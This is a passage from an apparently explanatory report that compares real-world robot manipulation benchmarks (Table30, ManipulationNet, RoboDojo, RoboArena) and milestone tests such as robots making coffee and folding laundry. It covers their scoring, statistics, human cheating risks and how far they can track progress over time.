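The first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, folding a dishcloth, plugging in network cables and watering a plant. Each policy gets ten trials per task, or 300 in all. Testers match each starting scene to a saved picture from demonstrations that the organisers keep out of the training data. Each trial is recorded as a success or failure, and also earns up to ten points for completed stages, minus half a point for each retry.

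In October 2025, the best policy was π0.5, with a success rate of about 43%. π0 reached 28%, and CogACT, a VLA from Microsoft, reached 12%. π0.5 stacked the bowls in all ten trials but never managed to water the plant, wipe the table or make a vegetable sandwich. By January 2026, Spirit v1.5, a policy from the start-up Spirit AI, had taken first place with 50.3%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). In November, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *榜单之外* (2026) that the top success rate was close to 70%, after several changes of leader.

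The best policy's failure rate thus fell by almost half in about a year. With 300 trials per policy, that drop is far too large to be chance, but the seven-point step from π0.5 to Spirit v1.5 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Table30 therefore provides scores for successive leaders on the same physical tasks, which the competitions did not.

It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. The leading entries in 2025 used a separate network for each task, fine-tuned on hundreds of demonstrations of that task. Teams can also watch videos of everyone's earlier runs. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that policies could overfit to the fixed starting scenes, though they had not seen this happen.

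A stricter setting requires one network to handle many tasks. The copy of π0.5 that succeeded in only 18% of trials was trained this way, with one network per type of robot. Results in this setting may have improved too. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 37.3% for a policy called DM0 in February 2026. The page doesn't name the setting, but its comparison score for π0.5 is the one from the stricter setting.

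Conditions at the site may also change over a year, as the light varies and the cameras gradually shift. Yakefu and colleagues describe a second procedure, not offered at launch, that would cancel out such changes. As in the Toyota study, a tester would run several policies on matched scenes in random order, without knowing which one was running. If the organisers compared π0.5 with the current leader in this way each year, they could separate real progress from changes in the set-up. They can run π0.5 themselves because its network is public, but they would need the developers' help to run a closed policy, since they never receive a copy.

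The organisers keep and publish recordings. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs to rescore the policies on Table30 with its own measures of progress. Researchers can also apply a new success criterion to old runs without a robot, but a recording can't show how an old policy would handle a new scene.

Entrants use someone else's robots but still pay for computing. Fine-tuning a policy for one task typically takes a day on a machine with eight AI chips. At $2 per chip-hour, fine-tuning for all 30 tasks would cost about $11,500.

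### ManipulationNet: sending out the objects

ManipulationNet lets each laboratory use its own robot, and standardises the objects, the instructions and the judging. Chen and colleagues designed it to balance three properties:

- **Realism:** The test takes place in the physical world.
- **Authenticity:** Every team does the same task with identical objects under the same rules, and the reported result is what actually happened.
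- **Accessibility:** Many groups can take part.

In their view, each older approach lacks one of these. Object sets don't guarantee authenticity, competitions exclude teams that can't attend, and simulators aren't realistic enough.

One of the first kits tests whether a robot can put steel pegs into holes. The pegs come in five shapes, from round to L-shaped, and each shape has four holes, with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 mm. The smallest clearance is thinner than a human hair. The board is transparent, which makes the holes hard for cameras to see. The test should stay useful for a long time, because a weak robot can manage the loose holes while a strong one may still fail at the tightest. Other tasks involve routing a cable around clips, clearing a cluttered table, rearranging objects according to an instruction, and building with coloured blocks.

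A laboratory can practise as much as it likes, but an official trial runs through ManipulationNet's software:

1. The team points a separate camera at the robot and starts the program, which immediately registers the trial with a central server. Each team gets a limited number of trials in a given period and can't hide a failed one.
2. The server sends a code that the team must show to the camera, which proves that the video does not predate the trial.
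3. During the trial, the server sends the instructions, for instance which blocks to stack. At random moments, it also requests a hash of the current video frame. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes it.
4. At the end, the program sends a hash of the whole video and then uploads the video itself. Committee members check the code, the hashes and the timing, and score every team by the same rules.

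These checks make it hard to pass off an old or edited video as a new trial, but they might not reveal a person off camera steering the arm.

ManipulationNet compares complete robots. A laboratory with a better gripper may beat one with a better policy, so the scores can't show whether grippers or policies improved from one year to the next. A forecaster who wants to know what robots can do may not need that distinction, since a buyer gets the gripper and the policy together. But the paper Chen and colleagues published in March 2026 gave forecasters little data to plot, because it had only preliminary results, each from a method built for one task.

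### RoboDojo: a test rig that others can copy

RoboDojo, which a group of universities released in July 2026, lets teams send commands to the organisers' robots over the internet or build a copy of the test rig from published plans. The rig's frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights relative to the table.

The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, with six real tasks on each of three two-armed robots. The organisers trained 30 policies for the simulated tasks and tested ten of them on the real robots, running 180 trials per policy. Three people score every real trial without knowing which policy they are watching. A full test of π0.5 took 202 minutes, or just over a minute per trial.

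π0.5 was again the best policy on real robots, but it succeeded in only 12.8% of trials. Experienced operators steering the same arms by teleoperation succeeded every time, so the arms were capable of every task. In simulation, the best policy reached 8.8% and the human operators 76%.

These low scores leave the best policies plenty of room to improve, but they don't distinguish the weaker ones well. Eight of the ten policies succeeded in fewer than 5% of their real trials, and three of those eight tied at three successes in 180. LIBERO has the opposite problem, since almost every recent policy scores near the maximum.

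The simulated and real rankings of the ten policies agree only moderately, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.58 calculated from *RoboDojo*'s partial-credit scores. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. PolaRiS and *RoboLab* agreed more closely with RoboArena, but RoboDojo's simulated and real tasks are different and were not meant to match.

The overall success rate varied little over three rounds of the real test, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. On a single task, the standard deviation was as high as 15.3 points, which is what four, five and seven successes in ten trials would give. Chance alone can explain both figures. For a policy that succeeds half the time, ten trials give a standard deviation of about 16 points. For π0.5, with its mix of success rates, 180 trials would give about two. The overall rate is stable partly because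 the scores are low, and a policy that nearly always fails has little room to vary. A policy that succeeded half the time on every task would have an overall standard deviation of almost four points.

RoboDojo also has stricter rules than RoboChallenge for its official leaderboard. A team must publish its trained network, code and test videos, and its policy must pass an additional check on scenes the organisers keep secret. Teams may test privately without publishing anything, but the organisers list those results separately as unverified.

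### How the three designs compare

| | RoboChallenge | ManipulationNet | RoboDojo (real tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the robots? | The organisers | Each laboratory | The organisers, or a laboratory that copies the rig |
| What stays the same? | Robots, cameras, tasks, starting scenes | Objects, instructions, judging | Robots, cameras, lights, tasks, starting scenes |
| Cost to enter | Computing | A robot, a camera and the kit | Computing, plus a rig for local tests |
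| Ways to cheat | Run a different policy from the one named, or let a person steer | Let a person steer from outside the picture | Tune for the public scenes, though the secret ones may expose this |
| Number of systems tested | 5 at launch, more since | A few preliminary ones | 10 |
| Can others retest old systems? | Only if the developers help or have published the network | Only if the laboratory has kept the robot and its software | Yes, for verified entries |

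The last row matters most for measuring a trend. All these tests will need changes as objects wear out, manufacturers discontinue arms and the best policies approach the maximum score. If the organisers can run old policies on the new version, they can link its results to those from the old one. RoboDojo's publication rule best protects their ability to do this, but it may keep out companies that don't want to give away their strongest policies.

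### Can the tests be linked?

Four of the policies discussed here have scores on both Table30 and RoboDojo's real tasks. In principle, they could link the two tests as the Epoch Capabilities Index links language benchmarks. If one number described each policy's capability and both tests had the same slope, moving from Table30 to RoboDojo would divide every policy's odds of success by the same factor. The table shows the factor for each of the three policies that succeeded at least once on RoboDojo.

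| Policy | Table30 | RoboDojo | Factor by which the odds fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 12.8% | about 5 |
| π0 | 28% | 1.7% | about 23 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 50% | 0.6% | about 180 |

The factors for π0 and Spirit v1.5 are very uncertain, because π0 succeeded only three times on RoboDojo and Spirit v1.5 only once. A steeper slope for RoboDojo could also explain why π0 falls further than π0.5. But no choice of slopes can explain why Spirit v1.5 beats π0.5 on Table30 and does far worse on RoboDojo. DM0 shows a similar pattern, with 37.3% on Table30 and no successes in 180 trials on RoboDojo. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, reports that Spirit AI also claimed first place in June on RoboArena, where laboratories compare policies in pairs.

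A likely reason is that different people prepared the policies. On Table30, teams fine-tune their own entries with up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, while RoboDojo's organisers trained all ten policies with 100 per task. Spirit v1.5 may learn poorly from so few examples, or the organisers may not have known the best settings for it. The organisers also report that DM0 often sent the arms unstable commands, which could be a weakness of the policy or a problem with its preparation.

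A contest in Shanghai in November 2026 showed how much preparation can matter. All 15 finalist teams had the same policy, LingBot-VLA 2.0, the same type of robot and 48 hours to prepare. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but these left out some test objects, such as a star fruit, so teams had to record more by teleoperation. 智东西 reports that one team added more than a hundred demonstrations and still did not beat its first-round result, because the new recordings did not match the tasks well. Other teams gained more by recording the movements and objects that had caused failures.

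Benchmark organisers could measure this effect by testing two copies of each policy, one fine-tuned by its developers and the other by the organisers, using the same demonstrations. A large gap between the two scores would mean that the result depended heavily on who had fine-tuned the policy.

New tests keep appearing. RoboColiseum published results for four general-purpose AI models in October 2026, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). Robots' Last Exam opened to the public on 28 November with ten workplace scenarios, including making milk tea and working a till, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). To make their results comparable with those from Table30 or RoboDojo, the organisers of these new tests would have to run several of the policies already tested there, including older ones such as π0.5 that no longer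 lead.

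## What does pairwise comparison across laboratories measure?

RoboChallenge and RoboDojo are designed to give every policy the same test, whereas RoboArena only requires the same conditions for the two policies in a single comparison. One laboratory can test towel folding while another tests drawer closing, and a statistical model combines the results into one ranking. This avoids most of the work of reproducing set-ups across laboratories. But the ratings measure which policies people prefer, and they are hard to compare from one year to the next.

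### One comparison, step by step

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) builds its system around DROID, a robot set-up that many universities already owned. DROID has a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper, a wrist camera and at least one other camera, all on a movable table. Policies trained on DROID's public demonstrations can often work in a new room without further training. An earlier project, RB2, also combined results from several laboratories, but it had to retrain its policies for every site and task.

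A comparison works as follows:

1. A person at one of the laboratories, the evaluator, asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and gives only network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know their names.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and types an instruction, such as putting toy ducks in a mug.
3. The first policy controls the arm until it finishes or time runs out. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second.
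4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred, and writes down why.
5. The program uploads the verdict and the recordings.

Policies run on the submitting team's own computers, as in RoboChallenge. A team earns one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs, and a shared allowance covers researchers without a robot.

In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the progress scores, usually for an understandable reason. In one case, both robots put a cup on the table, but one then returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing at the cup. Preferences therefore also reflect speed, neatness and apparent confidence, which a success rate does not measure.

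### From preferences to ratings

The standard way to turn such verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy a rating, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1 and a rival in place of the benchmark. If A's rating is one unit above B's, A wins 73% of the time. If B is also one unit above C, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if the two never met. One unit is about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable.

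The basic model treats every comparison alike, although a task that is far too hard for both policies says little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several classes, t. A class has a share of all comparisons, ν, and a difficulty, τ. Each policy also has an offset, ψ, for being better or worse than usual in that class:

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ))

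Within a class, A wins when it solves the task and B fails. Suppose again that A is one unit above B and that all offsets are zero. If the task's difficulty equals B's rating, A alone succeeds in 37% of comparisons and B alone in 13%. If the task is four units harder, these figures drop to about 5% and 2%. Hard tasks therefore rarely produce a winner, but the odds stay at 2.7 to 1 in A's favor. Only the offsets can change the odds, for instance when one policy is unusually good with cloth.

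The basic version of this model infers the classes from wins, losses and ties alone, without using the instruction or the scene. Seven policies form only 21 pairs, so the data amount to 21 sets of wins, losses and ties. With the default of 60 classes, the model has more than 500 numbers to fit. It can still produce a good ranking, because penalties keep the ratings and offsets small, but its difficulty estimates can't show whether evaluators chose harder tasks this year than last. A variant also uses the progress scores, which give it more information.

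### Two policies per task instead of seven

Atreya and colleagues tested the method at seven universities with seven policies. After each of the 612 comparisons, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. The average progress scores from these trials gave a reference ranking against which to check the method's own.

RoboArena's ranking matched this reference more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The model with task classes produced the closest match, ahead of plain Bradley–Terry and Elo. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

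RoboArena had an advantage in this comparison because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators, and shared 1,224 of its 4,284 trials with RoboArena. The conventional test used other tasks. One group of policies was also worse at nearly everything, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The experiment is good evidence that testing two policies per task gives nearly the same order as testing all seven, but weaker evidence that the order would hold for tasks chosen by other people.

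RoboArena has released its data in batches since August 2025. The *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) from Claru, a data vendor, lists 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials in the release of 17 July 2026, about six times as many sessions as in the 2025 experiment. Developers of other benchmarks now rely on RoboArena's results. NVIDIA, for example, checked *RoboLab* against them.

### When evaluators have a stake

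Under the credit system, evaluators come from the teams whose policies are competing. In 2025, Atreya and colleagues warned that they had not tested how much evaluators could distort the ranking if they tried.

A year later it became a practical problem. Pertsch (2026), writing for the maintainers in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, said they had seen some evidence of manipulation over the previous few weeks, part of it reported by other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

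Unfinished comparisons can bias the results if the evaluator can see which policy is losing. Suppose a policy would win half its comparisons if all of them were finished. If the evaluator abandons half of the comparisons that policy is about to lose, its recorded win rate rises to 67%, a gain of about 120 Elo points. Hiding the policies' names gives limited protection, because a team that hosts its own policy could in principle see from its server when that policy is moving the arm.

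Marking the policies with few comparisons warns readers about uncertain ratings, but it doesn't correct biased ones. The server could record how often each team abandons a comparison and whether the team's own policy was involved. It couldn't treat every abandoned comparison as cheating, since programs crash and networks fail.

Choosing the highest-rated of several entries can also inflate a rating, just as choosing the best checkpoint inflates a success rate. RoboArena takes its design from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two unnamed language models. Companies may test several variants of a model there before release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the resulting bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive, and mentions a former rule of waiting for 2,000 votes before listing a model tested this way. RoboArena had fewer than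 4,000 sessions across all its policies by July 2026, so the same bias would take much longer to fade.

### Can ratings show progress over time?

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry ratings matter, so all the policies in the pool could improve equally without their ratings changing.

Atreya and colleagues fit the ratings so that they average zero, which makes each policy's rating depend on which others have entered. Suppose three policies have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and a fourth enters that is two units better than the best of them. The average must still be zero, so the newcomer is rated 2.25 and the others fall to 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75. The former leader's rating has dropped by 0.75 without the policy getting any worse. A chart of the top rating would show a rise of only 1.25, from 1 to 2.25, although the new best policy is two units better than the old one.

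Plotting the differences between policies' ratings instead of the ratings themselves solves this problem. The choice of tasks is a harder problem because it changes the differences too. In this invented example, the same two policies, one old and one new, attempt two kinds of task. A policy wins if it succeeds and the other fails.

| Task | Old policy succeeds | New policy succeeds | Odds that the new policy wins | Gap in Elo points |
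|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cup | 90% | 95% | 2.1 to 1 | 130 |
| Wipe a board | 10% | 50% | 9 to 1 | 380 |

If evaluators moved from cups to boards from one year to the next, the gap would nearly triple with no change in either policy. Atreya and colleagues count it as an advantage that evaluators can choose harder tasks as policies improve. This helps in ranking this year's policies, since the test need never saturate as LIBERO did. But when the tasks change over time, progress could look larger or smaller than it was. If evaluators chose tasks on which both policies nearly always failed, their preferences would depend mostly on style, and a real improvement might barely show.

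The mix of tasks can affect which model comes first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly took first place on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Astra struggled with precise movements but did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. With a few more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first. RoboDojo's task list is at least fixed and public, whereas the tasks in RoboArena change with every session.

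RoboArena also tests only what one arm with a two-finger gripper can do at a table, so it can't measure how well a policy controls two arms or a walking robot. *RoboColosseum* (2026) also criticizes the use of a single arm type, and adds that free choice of tasks makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Its own open track also ranks policies by pairwise physical comparisons, and can direct costly trials to the pairs whose order is most uncertain.

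Even a stable rating would leave out the probability of success on a fixed task, which buyers need. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that preferences don't give this probability. A policy that beats its rival nine times in ten may succeed in 95% of trials or in 10%.

### What fixed reference policies would add

A reference policy is one that the organisers keep unchanged and continue to test. Setting its rating to zero every year gives the scale an origin that doesn't move when other policies enter or leave. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that tests robot models, uses π0 as the reference and expresses its index as the odds of beating it. In November, those odds were 104 to 1 for the best policy.

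At such odds, π0 is too weak a reference to measure the leader directly. It would win about one comparison in 105, and a single win in 100 would fit odds of 50 to 1 about as well as odds of 200 to 1. The organisers would need a series of references, with stronger ones added as policies improve. If a new policy beats π0.5 at 4 to 1, and π0.5 beats π0 at 5 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model puts the new policy's odds of beating π0 at 20 to 1, though each step adds its own error. π0.5 would be a useful intermediate reference, since it was still near the top of some leaderboards in June 2026.

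Two reference policies can reveal the effect of changing tasks, though they do not remove it. Neither π0 nor π0.5 changes, so their odds against each other should stay the same. Suppose π0.5 won 150 of 200 comparisons with π0 one year, for odds of 3 to 1 (95% interval about 2.2 to 4.1). If it won at 6 to 1 in another 200 comparisons a year later, the tasks, the scenes or the evaluators' preferences must have changed, and other rating gaps from the two years would not be comparable either.

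If the average progress score of an unchanged π0.5 fell from 60 one year to 45 the next, evaluators had probably chosen harder tasks or marked more strictly. To find out which, one group of people could rescore a mix of old and new videos, since RoboArena also collects recordings. If the gap remained, the tasks had become harder.

These checks stop working once the tasks are so hard that every reference policy scores zero. To cover that case, RoboArena would have to reserve some comparisons for a fixed list of tasks, including a few that no current policy can do, and store the objects and photographs of the starting scenes. At 2.4 minutes per trial and two trials per comparison, 200 comparisons would take 16 hours, or a little over two hours at each of seven laboratories.

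## What do milestones such as making coffee or folding laundry show?

Pairwise ratings rank policies without showing which tasks a robot can do. A milestone is one recognisable task, such as making a cup of coffee, that people treat as a sign of how far robots have come. Anyone can picture it, and forecasters can predict when a robot will achieve it. But a robot can reach a milestone by doing an easy version of the task or by succeeding only on its best attempt, and two robots that have both "folded laundry" may have done very different jobs.

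### The coffee test

The coffee test goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), he predicted in 2007 that robots would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee. Gunz thinks the coffee machine is the difficulty, because a person can work out how to use an unfamiliar one and a robot may not. Assembly Magazine reports that on another occasion Wozniak challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup.

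Other people have since turned these remarks into a test. As a prediction-market question words it, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients, and make the coffee. The robot can't rely on a map, and the coffee may be in a closed cupboard. The machine may take capsules, ground coffee or whole beans. The robot also can't repeat a rehearsed sequence, because nobody has recorded demonstrations in that kitchen. A robot arm bolted beside one espresso machine could make thousands of good cups without being able to find its way around a house, search for ingredients or adapt to a different machine.

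Making coffee is easier to demonstrate than making it in an unfamiliar kitchen. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen and can pour water from a kettle into a cup that a person is holding. To do this, the robot must respond to changes around it, which a fixed routine could not do. But the demonstration doesn't test whether the robot could find the coffee in a stranger's cupboards or operate a machine it had never seen.

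Forecasts of when a robot will pass differ by years. The small prediction market put the chance of success before 2029 at 56%, whereas Gunz cites a median expert forecast of 2034, which Imnovation's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work* attributes to a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The two groups may disagree, but they were also answering different questions. In the survey's version, the robot must make coffee without mistakes in three different unfamiliar places, each as complex as an ordinary home. A robot with a 60% chance of success in any one house would have a 22% chance of succeeding in three in a row.

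### Folding laundry since 2010

Robots have a longer record with laundry than with coffee. In 2010, researchers at Berkeley programmed a PR2, a general-purpose robot with two arms, to fold towels it had never seen. It folded all 50 towels it tried one at a time, and a pile of five, according to the team's paper as quoted by IEEE Spectrum. The robot was extremely slow, averaging 1,478 seconds (about 25 minutes) per towel, according to a reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010) that cites the paper.

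Much of the work was finding the towel's corners, so the team explored building a 3D model of the crumpled towel from several pictures. WGBH's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015) reported that Berkeley's robot could fold a towel in a minute and a half but could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie.

Later researchers replaced more of the hand-written procedure with learning. *SpeedFolding* (2022) trained a network on 2,200 practice movements that a robot made with a single T-shirt over 16 hours, then tested the robot on that shirt and two unfamiliar garments. On known garments, the gripper still held the cloth after more than 96% of its grasps.

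Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0 and π0.5, fine-tunes generalist policies to fold laundry. Epoch AI reports that the company's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen.

DYNA Robotics, a start-up, chose a simpler item and ran its robot for much longer. In April 2025, it announced that its DYNA-1 model had folded napkins for 24 hours without human intervention, at 60% of human throughput and with a 99.4% success rate (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025). The robot had to take each napkin from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin, and it folded more than 850 in total, according to *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the total as more than 700 and calls the run an internal test.

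Epoch AI reports that DYNA's system also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months at a business called Monster Laundry, and that 99% passed a quality check. A single robot working 16 hours a day, the longest shift heise online reports for DYNA's robots, would have had to fold about 140 towels an hour. That is four times the rate in the napkin run, so either the towels were much quicker to fold or several robots shared the work.

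The table sets these results side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| System and item | Place | Speed | Success | Interventions | New items or places | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley PR2, towels, 2010 | Laboratory | About 25 minutes each | 50 of 50 | None | Unseen towels | The researchers |
| *SpeedFolding*, T-shirt, 2022 | Laboratory | – | Over 96% of grasps | – | Two unseen garments | The researchers |
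| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | – | About 5 times slower than a person on simple items | 95% | – | 50 new items in a new home, with π0.6 | The company |
| Physical Intelligence, jeans | – | At least 10 times slower than a person | 75% | – | – | The company |
| DYNA-1, napkins, 2025 | Company test | 60% of human speed | 99.4% | None in 24 hours | One kind of item | The company |
| DYNA, towels | Commercial laundry | – | 99% passed a quality check | – | Ten clients, uniform items | Epoch AI |

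### Why these results do not form a curve

Robots' success rates at folding were 100% in 2010 and 95% or 99.4% fifteen years later, but these figures don't show that robots got worse. The difference between 100% and 99.4% could easily be chance, because a robot that succeeds 99.4% of the time would fold 50 towels in a row without a failure about three times in four. The 95% figure is for T-shirts and shorts, which are harder to fold than towels.

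Folding speed also gives an odd picture of progress. Berkeley's robot folded about 2.4 towels an hour in 2010 and 40 in 2015. DYNA-1 folded about 35 napkins an hour in 2025, and an improved version folds about 40 shirts an hour, according to Epoch AI. Judged by speed alone, robots seem to have made no progress for a decade, although the later ones could fold a variety of shirts or work all day without help.

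Comparing each robot with a person doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which person. DYNA-1 folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, at 60% of human throughput. That implies a person folds about one napkin a minute, which seems slow for four folds. Against a faster person, the same run would score well below 60%. Purpose-built equipment makes the comparison harder. FANUC's *Wäscherei Aschenbrenner GmbH* describes a system in a German industrial laundry that prepares up to 700 towels an hour for folding machines.

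Papers also define "success" differently. In *Learning Keypoints from Synthetic Data for Robotic Cloth Folding* (2022), a fold succeeds if opposite corners of the towel roughly coincide, and the researchers partly folded some of the larger towels before the robot started. *FASTER* (2026) scores towel folding in four steps, with half a point for a step that needs several attempts or leaves the cloth badly aligned. A robot that needed several attempts at each of two grasps and then made two badly aligned folds would score 50%, but the 2022 paper's rule might count the same towel as a full success if the corners roughly met at the end.

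A recent policy on a cheap arm can still fail to fold a towel. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) describes a two-finger gripper that often failed to slide under the edge of a towel lying flat on the table, which kept the robot from making the first fold. When it did lift the towel, the cloth could slip or wrinkle into a shape that was rare in the training data, and the robot hesitated or stopped. Berkeley's 50 out of 50 therefore did not carry over to every later robot.

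The closest thing to a trend comes from Weave, whose robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat using Physical Intelligence's models. The robots fold T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers of many sizes, and remote staff intervene when a fold isn't presentable. In Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave reports that the robots worked autonomously for a larger share of the time with π0.6 than with π0.5. This comparison is more informative than the one between Berkeley and DYNA because the company and the type of work stayed the same while the model changed.

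Weave then compared two versions of π0.6, one of which had Weave's own laundry data in its pretraining. That version needed half as many interventions per load and missed 42% fewer grasps. The improvement is useful to Weave's customers, but it doesn't show how the robot would do with another company's laundry. A forecaster who plotted both gains on one line would be combining the effect of a better model with the effect of more training on the same job.

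Physical Intelligence has also changed what it tries to improve. The company describes π*0.6, from November 2025, as a way of learning from experience to raise success rates and throughput. Its next model, π0.7, can direct robots to do tasks they were never explicitly trained on, according to a news brief from OODA Loop. Counting shirts folded per hour or mistakes made would not measure that ability.

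### The Robot Olympics

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson argues that folding may be a poor guide to general ability because it suits current robots unusually well. A robot can fold a T-shirt with a gripper that only opens and closes, without a sense of touch or much force at the wrist, and an error of one to three centimetres does little harm. Holson therefore proposed 15 chores that he thought would require new abilities, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs).

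Holson's rules required an autonomous general-purpose robot and an uncut video at normal speed. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. The first to succeed at each task would win a medal. By mid-October, IHMC Robotics had won a medal with a robot that took 18 seconds to open a door with a round knob and walk through it.

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published results for most of the other tasks, including using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) claims gold in three events and silver in the other two. The company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, with less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. The fine-tuned models succeeded 52% of the time on average, and scored 72% with partial credit for progress. A comparison model that had not been pretrained on robot data never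 succeeded and scored 9% for progress.

This was a better test than most company demonstrations, because an outsider had chosen the tasks and published them in advance. Holson had forecast that the hardest tasks would take a year or more, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that robots completed 11 of the 15 within months. He had assumed that using a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, but the robots managed with cameras alone. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15.

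A medal is weak evidence of reliability because it requires only one success. At the average success rate of 52%, a robot has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. Holson himself warns that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different sock, table or light, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

Physical Intelligence's robot also did some tasks differently from how Holson's rules specified. The rules had someone drop a keyring into the robot's hand and required the robot to align the key without putting it down, but the company's robot picked the key up from a table. It peeled an orange with a tool, which broke the rules, and the company did not count the result. It could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve. With a new gripper, the robot might therefore win that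 medal without any improvement in the policy's general ability.

Holson then published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, whose tasks include separating an egg and putting on a duvet cover. Some readers had complained that robots were waving a sponge around without cleaning much, so one new task requires the robot to wipe up a ketchup spill and leave no residue. But he dropped the rule requiring normal-speed video because companies kept speeding theirs up. A count of medals per year would now combine results from different tasks and rules.

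### Epoch AI's five stages

*Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 report from Epoch AI, defines 14 tasks and reviews the evidence on each for reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new objects and places. It counts only robots that act without human control, and for each task it considers whichever robot does best. One task requires a robot to connect at least three kinds of cable in and around a standard desktop PC, which must then start up normally. In the laundry task, the robot may take up to ten times as long as a person, and an average person should find the folding satisfactory.

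Each task then gets one of five ratings.

| Stage | Evidence required | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting PC cables, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
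| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability | Handling packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Transporting a person in a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots work commercially with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items, manoeuvring underwater |

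Of the 11 industrial and household tasks in Epoch AI's review, only warehouse picking had reached production. Epoch AI considers transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck, since most of the robots it reviewed had trained for a specific task in a specific setting. Laundry and tidying were exceptions because Physical Intelligence had shown robots doing both in unfamiliar homes.

The stages are more useful for tracking one task over time than for comparing different tasks. The cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while the laundry task excludes shirts that need unbuttoning. If cooking had meant making one sandwich, it would probably have received a higher rating. A single stage can also cover very different levels of reliability. Package handling and tidying both count as validated in the lab, but Figure's robot handled packages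 with a claimed 95% accuracy in an hour-long uncut video, while Physical Intelligence's tidying robot often failed on its first try.

Later evidence challenges the laundry rating most. Epoch AI wrote that nobody had commercially deployed a robot for the full range of basic clothing, but Weave's robots fold many kinds of clothes for paying customers. This fits Epoch AI's description of a pilot deployment, except that remote staff still step in. Whether laundry has moved up a stage therefore depends on how much help a robot can have and still count as autonomous.

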